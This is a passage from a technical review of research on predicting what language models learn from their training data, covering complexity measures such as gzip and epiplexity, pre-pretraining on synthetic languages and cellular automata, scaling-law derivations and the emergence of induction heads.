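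The Lempel-Ziv complexity of the automaton's output correlated positively with the score on all four tasks. The last column gives approximate sample sizes inferred from the published p-values.

| Task | Score | Correlation with Lempel-Ziv complexity | Variation explained | Implied number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy reasoning | Efficiency | 0.73 | 54% | 100 |
| Nim | Efficiency | 0.63 | 40% | 45 |
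| Chess | Final accuracy | 0.44 | 19% | 34 |
| Hard reasoning | Efficiency | 0.39 | 15% | 76 |

These correlations are respectable for a measure that takes seconds to compute and uses no information about chess. But the measure did worst on the hard reasoning task and on chess, the tasks most like the abilities people want to forecast. If the easy task really involved 100 models, some of them must have learned equivalent rules, so they are not all independent evidence.

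### Is there a best level of complexity?

Zhang and colleagues argue that performance peaks at an intermediate level of complexity, the "edge of chaos", where data are hard to predict but still have structure. As evidence, they report that models trained on some chaotic class III rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on hard reasoning and chess, while those trained on class IV rules did best on chess.

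The evidence for a peak is much weaker than the evidence for the upward trend. The paper reports positive correlations over the whole range of complexity, but it reports no test of whether a curve with a peak fits better than a straight line. On average, class III beat classes I and II on the reasoning tasks. By the usual count, only four of the 88 distinct rules belong to class IV, so its lead on chess is based on very few distinct rules.

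Another possible explanation for two of the three weak rules, 150 and 105, is that gradient descent has trouble learning them, whatever their level of randomness. Rule 150 sets a cell to 1 when an odd number of the three cells it depends on are 1, and rule 105 does so when the number is even. Both are parity problems, in which knowing two of the three cells doesn't help predict the result. Networks tend to learn simple correlations first, and parity problems have none. This doesn't explain the third weak rule, 146, which is not a parity rule.

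In the one-step task that Zhang and colleagues used, the current row completely determines the next one under every rule, except for cells at the edge of the window. Their suggestion that chaotic rules are too random to predict therefore can't be literally true of this task. Chaos makes prediction harder only over many steps, as when Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for 48 steps. Yet the models that predicted one step ahead did better on the new tasks than those that predicted five steps ahead.

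Another problem is that models trained on more complex rules probably also had more training. Zhang and colleagues stopped training each model when its validation loss stopped improving, and they found that more complex rules took more data to learn. The plots include a transformer with random weights as a baseline, but the correlations only compare rules with each other. A frozen random network can already provide useful features, and training on a trivial rule might destroy them, so harm from simple data could explain part of the trend.

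One control supports the view that the models learn something from the dynamics. When the researchers shuffled the rows in time, models took many more epochs to reach 80% on the easy task, and some never did. Shuffling leaves every row intact and removes only the connection between one row and the next. It should not make the data much more compressible, so Lempel-Ziv complexity would not reflect the difference.

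### Attention to past rows

A model can predict an automaton perfectly by learning its eight-entry rule and looking only at the current row. Zhang and colleagues measured the models' average attention to the last ten rows before the target and found that it had a correlation of 0.66 with Lempel-Ziv complexity. They infer that models trained on complex data learn a more elaborate solution that uses earlier rows, and conjecture that this is why these models transfer better.

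The measure doesn't quite support that inference, because the last ten rows include the current one. An attention head focused only on the current row would average 0.1 over those ten rows, while one that attended equally to all 60 would average about 0.017. The simple solution could therefore score higher than one that uses the whole history. The plots for individual rules are more informative. The model for rule 179, whose pattern repeats every two steps, attended to every other row. But the researchers would have to change the earlier rows to test whether the prediction depends on them.

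### The same chess games in two orders

Datasets generated by different rules differ in many ways at once. Finzi and colleagues avoided this problem by training transformers on the same chess games written in two ways. One version listed the moves and then the final board, and the other gave the final board first. Someone with unlimited computing power could convert either version into the other, so the two versions contain the same Shannon information.

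Predicting the moves of a game from the final board is harder than predicting the board from the moves. A model given the moves can apply them in order to work out the board, but a model given the board has to work backwards to the moves that might have led there. The version of the data that put the board first had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, although the gap vanished at small computing budgets. Finzi and colleagues suggest that small models learn only surface statistics, which both versions share.

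The researchers then tested both models on chess puzzles and on judging which side was ahead in a position. The models were equally accurate on the puzzles, but the board-first model was better at evaluating positions. It also had higher training loss and higher epiplexity, so a developer choosing a model for position evaluation would have done better to select for high epiplexity than for low loss.

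The comparison is well designed, but it covers only two datasets, so epiplexity had an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck. The board-first model has to use a finished board to predict the moves in every game, and evaluating a position requires the same skill. The moves-first model never has to do this because nothing comes after the board. This difference explains the advantage on one task and not the other at least as well as a general increase in structure does.

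### Brackets before English

Most recent transfer experiments have a more practical aim. In pre-pretraining, researchers train a model briefly on artificial data before its ordinary pretraining on text, hoping that it will then need less text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) tried to predict which formal languages would help. Hu, Petty and colleagues proposed that a useful language should have nested structure, as English does, and a C-RASP program, so that a transformer can learn it in a way that works on inputs of any length.

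They chose four languages that cover the combinations of Chomsky level and membership in C-RASP, and used each to pre-pretrain a transformer with 160 million weights.

| Language | Example | Chomsky level | In C-RASP? | Effect on loss on English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | ((())) | Context-free | Yes | Improved |
| Many types, correctly nested | ([{}]) | Context-free | No | Improved, second best |
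| Many types, pairs may cross | ([{])} | Context-sensitive | Yes | Improved most |
| Any string written twice | 123123 | Context-sensitive | No | No improvement |

The Chomsky level alone doesn't predict how much a language helps here, since the best and worst languages are both context-sensitive. Also requiring a C-RASP program correctly identifies the best language. But nested brackets of many types, which have no C-RASP program, helped more than nested brackets of a single type, which have one. Nested structure separates the three languages that helped from the one that didn't, so C-RASP adds little beyond distinguishing between the top two. It's hard to draw a stronger conclusion from only four languages.

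In a larger test, Hu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on 1.63 billion tokens of text. A model that started with about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English. For every formal language that helped, the benefit grew with more pre-pretraining up to a point, then shrank.

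### Neural cellular automata before English

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) varied complexity directly. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells whose update rule is a small neural network. Their grids were 12 by 12, with ten possible states per cell. Every training sequence came from a new network with random weights, so a model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids in the sequence. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on a single rule, which it could memorize.

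The researchers measured complexity with gzip, a compression program based on the Lempel-Ziv algorithm. The score is the compressed size as a percentage of the original size. They mostly used sequences that scored above 50% and trained models on 164 million tokens of them before switching to text, mathematics or code.

In models with 1.6 or 3 billion weights, pre-pretraining lowered perplexity (2 raised to the average loss in bits) by 4 to 6%. These models needed roughly 23 to 38% fewer tokens to reach the final perplexity of an ordinary model. They even did better than models whose first phase used 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

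The best level of complexity depended on the target. The least compressible automata (above 50%) worked best for web text, while those in the 30 to 40% band worked best for computer code. The targets differ in the same direction, with gzip scores of 60 to 70% for web text and 32% for code. Lee and colleagues suggest matching the complexity of the artificial data to that of the target. If this holds up, a developer could use it to choose data before training. But the rule is based on so few target domains that it could easily be a coincidence.

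Another experiment gave evidence against the matching rule. The researchers set the number of states per cell to 2, 10 or 15. Automata with more states are less compressible, so the rule would favour them for web text. But automata with two states kept improving the models as the amount of artificial data grew, while the benefit from the others levelled off. Two ways of raising the same score had different effects, so the score can't be the only thing that matters.

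### What happened in the replications

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of the automaton experiments with a model of 400 million weights. With the original settings, pre-pretraining lowered perplexity by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% in the original study. Changing only the scale of the random initial values in the token embeddings improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0%, and the benefit of pre-pretraining disappeared.

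Lee and colleagues had tested whether better starting weights could explain their result. One scheme imitated the attention patterns of trained models and another copied simple statistics from a pre-pretrained model, but neither helped much. These controls evidently missed the setting that mattered. Stern and colleagues did not search again for the best amount of automaton data after changing that setting, so a smaller benefit might remain.

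In further experiments with both automata and crossing brackets, pre-pretraining was given its own extra computation, and the starting weights were tuned for every method. Pre-pretraining still helped when only 50 or 100 million tokens of text followed, but the benefit was gone by a billion. When the artificial data had to share a fixed computing budget with text, training on both never gave a lower loss than training on text alone, even when the only text available was 100 million tokens that the model had to train on repeatedly.

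The ranking of the artificial sources also changed with the amount of computation and the share of it used for artificial data. A measure that gives each source a fixed score therefore can't predict the ranking across these settings.

The bracket results are also unstable. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested nested and crossing brackets on six European languages and trained every setup from three random starting points. Of the 48 setups that used their smallest models, 20 needed fewer tokens with pre-pretraining in all three runs, 6 needed more in all three, and the other 22 varied in direction between runs. English accounted for 7 of the 20 consistent gains, which broadly confirms the earlier result for small English models. Hu and colleagues' result for a billion-weight model came from a single run.

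Riazhskykh and colleagues also tested a version of the matching idea. They expected crossing brackets to help most in languages with more crossing dependencies, meaning that lines drawn between related words in a sentence cross more often, but they found no stable correlation. Of the more than 20 linguistic properties they examined, almost none were related to the gains.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They pre-pretrained models of up to seven billion weights on crossing brackets, then trained them on as many as 100 billion tokens of text and code. In the three longest runs, the pre-pretrained model's average score on ten benchmarks was higher than the ordinary model's at all 14 points of comparison, typically by about one percentage point. For a model with three billion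 weights, pre-pretraining saved at least 21 billion tokens.

These results conflict with those of Stern and colleagues less than they seem to. Yamaguchi and colleagues report benchmark scores but don't claim a lower loss. They did not vary the starting weights, and they ran most of their setups only once. Stern and colleagues did check benchmarks in a model of 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens, and found no overall gain. It is still unclear whether the benefit exists only in larger models, or only with starting weights that leave room for improvement.

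### Complexity or a shared circuit

Even if the benefits are real, complexity may not cause them. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on several simple sources and then on basic tasks, with ten runs for each combination. Training first on nested brackets raised accuracy at finding one item in a long list from 10% to 98%. The cellular automaton rule 110 was the best preparation for adding numbers with the digits reversed. If one source is better for recall and another for addition, no single score per source can predict both results.

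Randomness alone doesn't make synthetic data useful for pre-pretraining. Hu and colleagues found that random strings made the later loss on English worse than no pre-pretraining. They also generated versions of the crossing-bracket data that matched only the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples. These versions are at least as unpredictable as the original, so their Lempel-Ziv complexity should be at least as high, yet all of them transferred worse. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that shuffling the symbols within each sequence removed the benefit. Measures of structure, such as excess entropy and epiplexity, do better on these controls because they give low scores to random strings.

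The alternative explanation is that the artificial source and the target need some of the same circuits. Hu and colleagues looked for shared circuits by training a model on brackets and removing the half of its attention heads that mattered least for brackets. They then trained the full model on English and removed the same heads again. With the remaining heads, the model predicted English much better than it did with a random half. The model therefore used some of the heads it had developed for brackets to predict English.

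In the automaton experiments, resetting the attention layers before the switch to text did more damage than resetting any other part. Lee and colleagues also searched the trained models for attention heads that behave like induction heads. They set the threshold so that about 1% of heads in untrained models would pass. Roughly a fifth of the heads in the automaton models passed, 22 times as many. They compared the automaton models only with untrained ones, though, and a short period of training on text might produce such heads too.

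Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that the shared ability is retrieving something from a specific earlier position. To close a bracket, a model has to find the one it matches, and to predict an automaton, it has to find the same cell in the previous grid. Both sources helped their models, by 1.3 and 1.2 points on average. In a third task, Set, the model copies a list and leaves out repeated items, so it only has to know whether an item has appeared, not where. Training on Set lowered the average score by 7.2 points. Crossing brackets also improved the models' recall of word lists in all 12 main comparisons, but their effect on grammar was small and inconsistent.

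Several results don't fit this explanation, though it is attractive because someone could apply it to a new source just by reading the source's rules. Writing a string twice requires retrieval from a specific position at every step of the second half, yet it was the only language that didn't help in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Training on Set improved models in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which used much shorter sequences and smaller models. At the end of Yamaguchi and colleagues' longest run on web text, the benchmark gain was 1.6 points, even though the model recalled word lists slightly less well than the ordinary model.

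Researchers also disagree about where the useful learning is stored. Jiang and colleagues found that the multilayer perceptrons carried more of the benefit for natural language and the attention layers more of it for code. Lee and colleagues found that keeping the multilayer perceptrons worsened results on web text. Both could be right, since their source data differ, but then the shared circuit depends on both the source and the target.

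It is also unclear how much of this learning survives. In Stern and colleagues' experiments, the models' loss on the artificial data began to rise as soon as training switched to text. Mixing in the artificial data throughout training prevented this but did not reliably improve the models' predictions of text. The rising loss is only indirect evidence against shared circuits, because a model could forget how to predict brackets and still keep a head that finds matching items.

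The correlation between epiplexity and transfer in the *PRECOCIAL* study is compatible with both explanations, because a source that requires a model to form a useful circuit usually also takes longer to learn, which raises its epiplexity. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would need to compare pairs of sources with equal epiplexity, where only one source in each pair requires the circuit. None of these studies included that comparison.

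## Measurements on natural corpora

Because the rules that generate English are unknown, researchers mostly measure its structure with trained language models. A model's average loss on a text is an upper bound on the entropy. A forecast based on this measurement therefore depends on the same kind of system it is meant to predict.

### The entropy of English

Shannon used a guessing game to estimate the entropy of printed English at roughly 1 bit per character. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, got a similar figure from a language model with 70 billion weights. They added up the model's surprisal on each of 925 Reddit stories, plotted the totals against story length and fitted a straight line. The slope was 3.7 bits per token, or about 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

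The estimated entropy of a text corpus depends heavily on the compressor or model used to measure it. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) quote 2.58 bits per byte for the compression program gzip on Wikipedia text and 0.85 for a transformer, where a byte is about one character. So a transformer can predict about two thirds of the apparent randomness that remains after gzip compression. Larger models have reached about 0.54 bits per byte on a different collection. Badger and Neligeorge consider accurate entropy estimates from ordinary language models computationally infeasible at present.

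Entropy also varies with genre, and Zhong and colleagues tried to explain why. They had a language model divide each text into at most $K$ coherent chunks, then divide each chunk in the same way, down to single tokens where possible. They compared the chunk sizes with those from a mathematical model that splits text at random, and chose the $K$ that fitted best. The best $K$ was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for children's stories written by people, 4 for the Reddit fiction and 6 for modern poetry. The entropy of the trees formed by this random splitting, calculated from $K$ alone, came close to the language model's estimate for all four. For the Reddit fiction it was 3.6 bits per token.

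This agreement is hard to interpret. The entropy of a tree measures uncertainty about where the cuts fall and doesn't depend on which words fill the chunks. Also, with only four corpora, two quantities that both rise from simple stories to poetry could match by chance.

### Loss that keeps falling with context

Zhong and colleagues' straight line implies that every token in a story is equally hard to predict on average. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how loss changes with the amount of preceding text. They ran four models, with between 1 and 8 billion weights, on long documents from the web corpus C4. The loss kept falling up to the longest contexts they tried, about 10,000 characters, and showed no sign of levelling off.

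Three of the four models disagreed at short distances but agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, so the slow fall in loss is probably a property of the text. The loss also fell slowly on Wikipedia, but it seemed to plateau on poetry. About half of the fall in the models' average uncertainty came from a growing group of tokens that they could predict with near certainty.

In the C4 measurements, the amount of context is also the position in the document, so later passages might be easier to predict for some reason other than having more context. This is less of a concern for Wikipedia, where the researchers cut long articles into several separate strings. They also counted pairs of characters directly, without a model, and found that characters thousands of positions apart in C4 still carry a little information about each other.

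Excess entropy adds up the gaps between $h(L)$, the uncertainty given the previous $L-1$ symbols, and the entropy rate $h$. If the uncertainty is still falling at 10,000 characters, a predictor with a shorter window can't be optimal. But the sum may still be finite, depending on how fast the gaps shrink. Suppose the first gap is 1 bit. If the gaps shrink as $1/L^2$, the sum never exceeds 1.65 bits. If they shrink as $1/\sqrt{L}$, the sum is about 19 bits after 100 symbols and 199 bits after 10,000, and it has no limit. In general,

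$$h(L) - h \propto L^{-\gamma} \ \text{ with } 0<\gamma<1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_{L=1}^{N}\,[\,h(L)-h\,] \propto N^{1-\gamma}$$

which would put English in the power-law class of predictive information.

Measurements can't settle whether English belongs there, because nobody knows its entropy rate $h$. Scheibner and colleagues' results are compatible with $h = 0$, as Hilberg's analysis implied, but the loss falls much more slowly than data from shorter contexts had suggested. If $h$ is zero, all the entropy of a text counts as excess entropy. If the loss curve flattens somewhere beyond 10,000 characters, the excess entropy could be finite and very large. Either way, we can't assign a corpus a reliable excess entropy for making predictions. The exponent $\gamma$ is easier to estimate, at least over a limited range.

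The cause of the fall is also uncertain. One possibility is a hidden variable that stays constant through a document, such as its topic, which a reader can identify more precisely as the text goes on. Scheibner and colleagues point out that this alone would leave very little randomness, less than half a bit per character, once the topic was known. The alternative is direct dependence between distant passages. The two explanations would suggest quite different internal representations, but the entropy curve doesn't distinguish between them.

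The researchers trained one of the models themselves and also followed its curve during training. The loss at short contexts soon approached its final value, while the loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. This fits the bias towards nearby symbols in the experiments on interleaved languages.

### Predicting scaling laws with gzip

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs. It gives the loss of a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens:

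$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and larger exponents mean faster improvement. If these constants depend on the data in a regular way, a developer could predict part of a training run's outcome from the dataset.

In an early attempt, *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024) generated text from six random context-free grammars of increasing complexity and trained models of six sizes on up to 100 million tokens of each. The published table gives fitted constants for five datasets. As the gzip-compressed size rose from 12% to 60% of the original, $b$ fell from 1.31 to 0.14 and $a$ from 1.05 to 0.56.

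The exponents determine how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. If the budget grows a hundredfold, the fitted law for the most compressible text gives an optimal model 13 times larger, trained on 8 times as much data. For the least compressible text, it gives a model only 2.5 times larger, trained on 40 times as much data.

Anyone can compute a gzip score in seconds before training, so it is available early enough for a forecast. Pandey also ran two controls. The trend remained when all the grammars had the same vocabulary size, and three grammars with different rules but similar gzip scores had similar constants.

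The statistical evidence is weak, though. Straight lines through five points gave p-values of 0.008 for $b$ and 0.043 for $a$. A loss can't be negative, but four of the five fits put $L_\infty$ below zero, in one case at −1,693, so the other constants from those fits are doubtful too. The line for $b$ falls below zero at gzip scores above about 66%, which would mean that more data makes a model worse. Pandey acknowledges that the study doesn't show the method works on real datasets.

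### Deriving the exponent from text statistics

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, replace the regression with a derivation. They consider models that are large enough and trained for long enough that only the amount of data limits them, and ask how much of the preceding text such a model can use.

The correlation between tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. A learner with $D$ training tokens can estimate a correlation only to within an error of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. Correlations weaker than this are lost in the noise, so the useful distance is

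$$n^{*} \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The uncertainty about the next token, given $n$ previous tokens, exceeds the entropy rate by an amount proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$. If the model makes good use of everything within $n^{*}$ and nothing beyond it, we can replace $n$ with $n^{*}$:

$$L(D) - L_\infty \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The predicted exponent is therefore $b = \gamma/(2\beta)$. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column, calculated from the exponents, gives the increase in data needed to halve the loss above $L_\infty$.

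| Corpus | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted $b$ | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | About 42 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | About 140 times as much |

Transformers trained from scratch on different amounts of each corpus improved at close to the predicted rates. The theory also implies that the learning curves for different context lengths should coincide after rescaling by the two exponents, and they roughly did. This is more convincing evidence for the theory than a match between two slopes.

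Only part of the prediction comes from the data alone. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated $\beta$ by counting pairs of tokens, but they estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of the model trained on the most data, one of the models whose losses they wanted to explain. Several architectures gave nearly the same $\gamma$, and the results also agreed with those of a method that looks up matching passages without training a neural network. A developer could therefore probably estimate $\gamma$ with an existing model and use that value to forecast the scaling of a new one.

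The theory also assumes that the model quickly learns to use all the context within reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for shallow networks and n-gram models. They tested only two corpora, and the useful distance never exceeded a few tens of tokens. They also fitted $\gamma$ to the losses without first subtracting an entropy rate, so the true $\gamma$ is higher if the entropy rate isn't negligible. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives a scaling law from the growth of entropy without the assumption about correlations, so a good fit to Cagnetta and colleagues' theory doesn't establish that its mechanism is right.

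Even a perfect prediction of $b$ would give only the slope of the average loss, and we can't predict from that slope when a particular ability will appear.

### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues estimated the epiplexity of web text, chess games and small images, using the same amount of compute for each and models of up to 160 million weights. Web text had the most epiplexity, then chess, then images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail in individual pixels. Epiplexity was also a tiny share of the total information in the web text and chess games.

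For larger datasets, they used scaling laws that other researchers had already published. If the budget is large enough that only the data matter, the prequential estimate (the area above the final loss) after $D$ tokens is

$$S \approx \int_0^{D}\frac{B}{x^{b}}\,dx - D\,\frac{B}{D^{b}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\,B\,D^{1-b}$$

With Cagnetta and colleagues' values of the exponent $b$, ten times as much text would have about 6.5 times the epiplexity for TinyStories and 7.2 times for WikiText. Text statistics could therefore help predict how epiplexity grows with the amount of text, although they don't provide the constant $B$ that sets its level.

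Finzi and colleagues extrapolated to a trillion tokens and $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, about as many as were used to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. Language again had the most epiplexity. Video had less than images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so similar.

The ranking fits the observation that pretraining on text helps with a wider range of tasks than pretraining on images, but that was already well known, and three kinds of data are too few to test a measure. The result also depends on how one turns an image into tokens. The estimated epiplexity was significantly higher with the scaling law for images encoded with a learned list of visual patterns than with the one for raw pixels.

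### Five domains of the Pile

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested whether the epiplexity of a text dataset predicts the performance of a model trained on it. They used the five largest domains of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. These domains were web pages, Wikipedia, medical papers, arXiv papers and computer code. For each domain, they trained a model with 124 million weights on 15 billion tokens, then tested all five models on seven sets of questions without further training.

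Domains with more epiplexity produced more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.88 ($p = 0.05$). The total size of the models' weights had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.01. With only five data points, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.88 correlation runs from about zero to 0.99. Su and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

A simpler possible explanation is that the tests favour web pages, which came first on both measures, while arXiv papers and code had the lowest scores on both. The test questions are mostly about everyday situations and school science, and they are written in ordinary English, so web pages resemble them more than code does. To rule this out, researchers would need tests that favour other domains, such as programming problems.

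The epiplexity values came from the same models' loss curves, so they describe finished runs and are not forecasts. Su and colleagues didn't report whether a small network would have given the same ranking in advance.

### Choosing and generating data by epiplexity

They did use the idea to control training. Their method, EpiSelect, repeatedly fits a scaling law to the model's loss on each domain and then draws more text from the domains that should add the most epiplexity. One more token from a domain slightly lowers the current loss, which increases the area for all the tokens already seen. If the domains don't affect each other, the gain per token is

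$$\frac{dS}{dn} = -n\,\frac{dL}{dn} = b\,(L - L_\infty)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens seen from that domain. The method therefore favours domains with a lot of removable loss that training is removing quickly. The full version also estimates how much each domain helps with the others.

Su and colleagues first tried selection methods on the Pile, where web pages make up 41% of the tokens in the version they used. A model trained on those pages alone did better than one trained with ADO, a leading selection method. The methods' results were very similar, and the share of web pages each one chose predicted how well it did. Earlier successes on the Pile may therefore be weak evidence that a method can identify useful data.

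The next experiments used the Common Pile, which has 30 domains and is more balanced than the earlier corpus. The table gives average accuracy on ten sets of questions, over three training runs.

| Method | 124 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling in proportion to domain size | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

At the smaller size, EpiSelect and ADO are practically tied. At the larger size, EpiSelect's lead of half a percentage point exceeds the variation between runs, but three runs at one model size don't show that the lead would keep growing. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of epiplexity, because the two methods differ both in their goals and in how they account for the effects of one domain on another.

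In the other experiment, Su and colleagues started with two copies of GPT-2, a generator that produced text and a learner that trained on it. They rewarded the generator when training on a batch of its text lowered the learner's loss on a sample of everything generated so far. Like epiplexity, this reward is low for both trivial text and noise.

As expected, a generator rewarded for text that GPT-2 could easily predict became very repetitive, and one rewarded only for the learner's progress on the latest batch drifted towards noise. The epiplexity reward kept the output closer to ordinary English, but training on that output still raised the learner's perplexity on real web text from 24.7 to 27.4.

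After fine-tuning on each task in GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, the learner averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original model. But a learner trained on text from an unmodified GPT-2 reached 76.0, and those trained with the two failed rewards reached 75.9 and 76.3, so most of the gain came from training on generated text of any kind. One task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, accounted for about 2.2 of the 2.8 points, and the original model's score on it varied widely between runs. When the generator and learner started from random weights, the method didn't help.

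### Compressibility and the dimension of activations

All these studies predict losses or test scores. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the question about internal representations by comparing the gzip size of a dataset with the number of dimensions that a model's activations occupy when the model processes that dataset.

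One study generated 17-word English sentences from a grammar with 12 variable positions and 50 possible words for each. In the most varied dataset, each word was chosen independently. In the others, words were chosen in fixed groups of two, three or four, which left fewer independent choices and made the sentences easier to compress. Each dataset also had a shuffled version, with the same words in random order. The study tested seven sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, as well as one Llama and one Mistral model.

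The researchers measured the linear and intrinsic dimensions of the activations. The linear dimension is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the activations. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the activations lie, which may be curved. A spiral drawn on paper has a linear dimension of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number is enough to locate a point along it.

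Gzip size strongly predicted the linear dimension. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.96 for five of the seven Pythia models, and 1.0 for Llama and Mistral. The exceptions were the Pythia models with 70 million weights (0.47) and 160 million weights (−0.50). Gzip size had no significant correlation with intrinsic dimension in any model. The effects of shuffling the words explain much of the difference. Shuffled text was harder to compress and had a higher linear dimension, but a much lower intrinsic dimension. Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension follows the surface variety of the text, while intrinsic dimension more closely reflects its meaning.

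Gzip needs no training run, but these correlations don't show that it can predict what a model will learn. Lee and colleagues compressed the sentences they used to test finished models, not the text the models had trained on. The correlations therefore show how one model responds to different inputs, all of them variations on a few artificial grammars. The link between gzip size and linear dimension was also present from the start of training, before the models had learned any English, so it seems to come from the architecture. To test whether gzip predicts learned representations, researchers would have to train the same architecture on many corpora with different gzip scores and compare the activations on a common set of sentences.

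## Training-run studies that forecast when a capability appears

Researchers study when particular abilities appear by saving copies of a model throughout training and testing each one. The best-studied case is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Induction heads form early and abruptly in transformers with at least two layers, and researchers can detect them with random text.

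These heads also contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without changes to its weights. Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that the whole circuit could form in a single layer. One-layer models then gained an in-context learning ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier than usual.

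### A formula based on training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text. They gave each saved copy of a model a random sequence twice in a row and measured how strongly its attention heads attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. This score stays near its starting level, climbs steeply and then flattens. They fitted three straight lines to the curve and took the first bend as the time when induction heads formed.

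They varied the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences per weight update, and the context size $C$, which is the number of tokens per sequence. After adding six Pythia models, they had 35 models in total, and they fitted this formula for the number of training tokens at which the heads form:

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Suppose $B = 16$ and $C = 1024$. The three factors are then about 574,000, 5.74 and 13.9, so the heads should form after about 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates of 16,384 tokens each. Doubling the batch size would raise the number of tokens needed by 55% but lower the number of updates by 23%.

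The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but over such a wide range that still leaves room for sizeable errors. With the settings in the example, three training runs formed heads after about 3,200 updates on average, or 53 million tokens, which is 15% more than the formula gives. For Pythia's settings, the formula gives 0.82 billion tokens, but Howe found almost no sign of induction in these models at 1.07 billion tokens and a strong effect in the next saved copy, at 2.1 billion. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 80% of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

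Model size made no detectable difference across the range from 50 million to 7 billion weights, but all the evidence above 350 million weights comes from Pythia models, which share the same batch size and context size.

The formula can forecast timing before a run starts because it uses only settings that the developer has already chosen. It includes nothing about the data, but the study could hardly have found an effect of data on timing because, of its 35 models, all those outside the Pythia family were trained on the same web corpus.

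### Repeated pairs of tokens

Aoyama and colleagues examined the role of data separately by selecting web text so that a chosen share of passages contained a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens. When only 30% of passages had such a pair, no induction heads formed. Above that level, more repetition made the heads develop faster once they had started to form, but had no statistically significant effect on when they started. They tended to start earlier with more repetition, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect.

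The researchers then described repetition with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens in a passage that have already appeared in it. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "the old man met the old woman near the town", three of the ten words are repeats: the second and third "the" and the second "old". Only the second "the" is followed by the same word as before, so the frequency is 0.3 and the reliability is 1/3.

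To vary the two numbers independently, they generated artificial text from the pair frequencies of real English and trained 60 models on it, with a context of 64 tokens. A curve separated the models that formed strong induction heads from those that did not:

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1, the text needs a reliability of about 0.37 to reach the curve, and at 0.5 it needs about 0.20. Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5 has the same number of repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.1, but heads formed only in the first case. This makes sense, because a model gains little from copying if the copied token is usually wrong.

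Anyone can calculate both numbers before training a model, so the curve gives a forecast based on data alone. Aoyama and colleagues also measured four real corpora, so the curve can be checked against natural text. The table uses passages of 64 tokens, and its last column is calculated from the curve's formula.

| Corpus | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web pages) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
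| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Dolma (mixed sources) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

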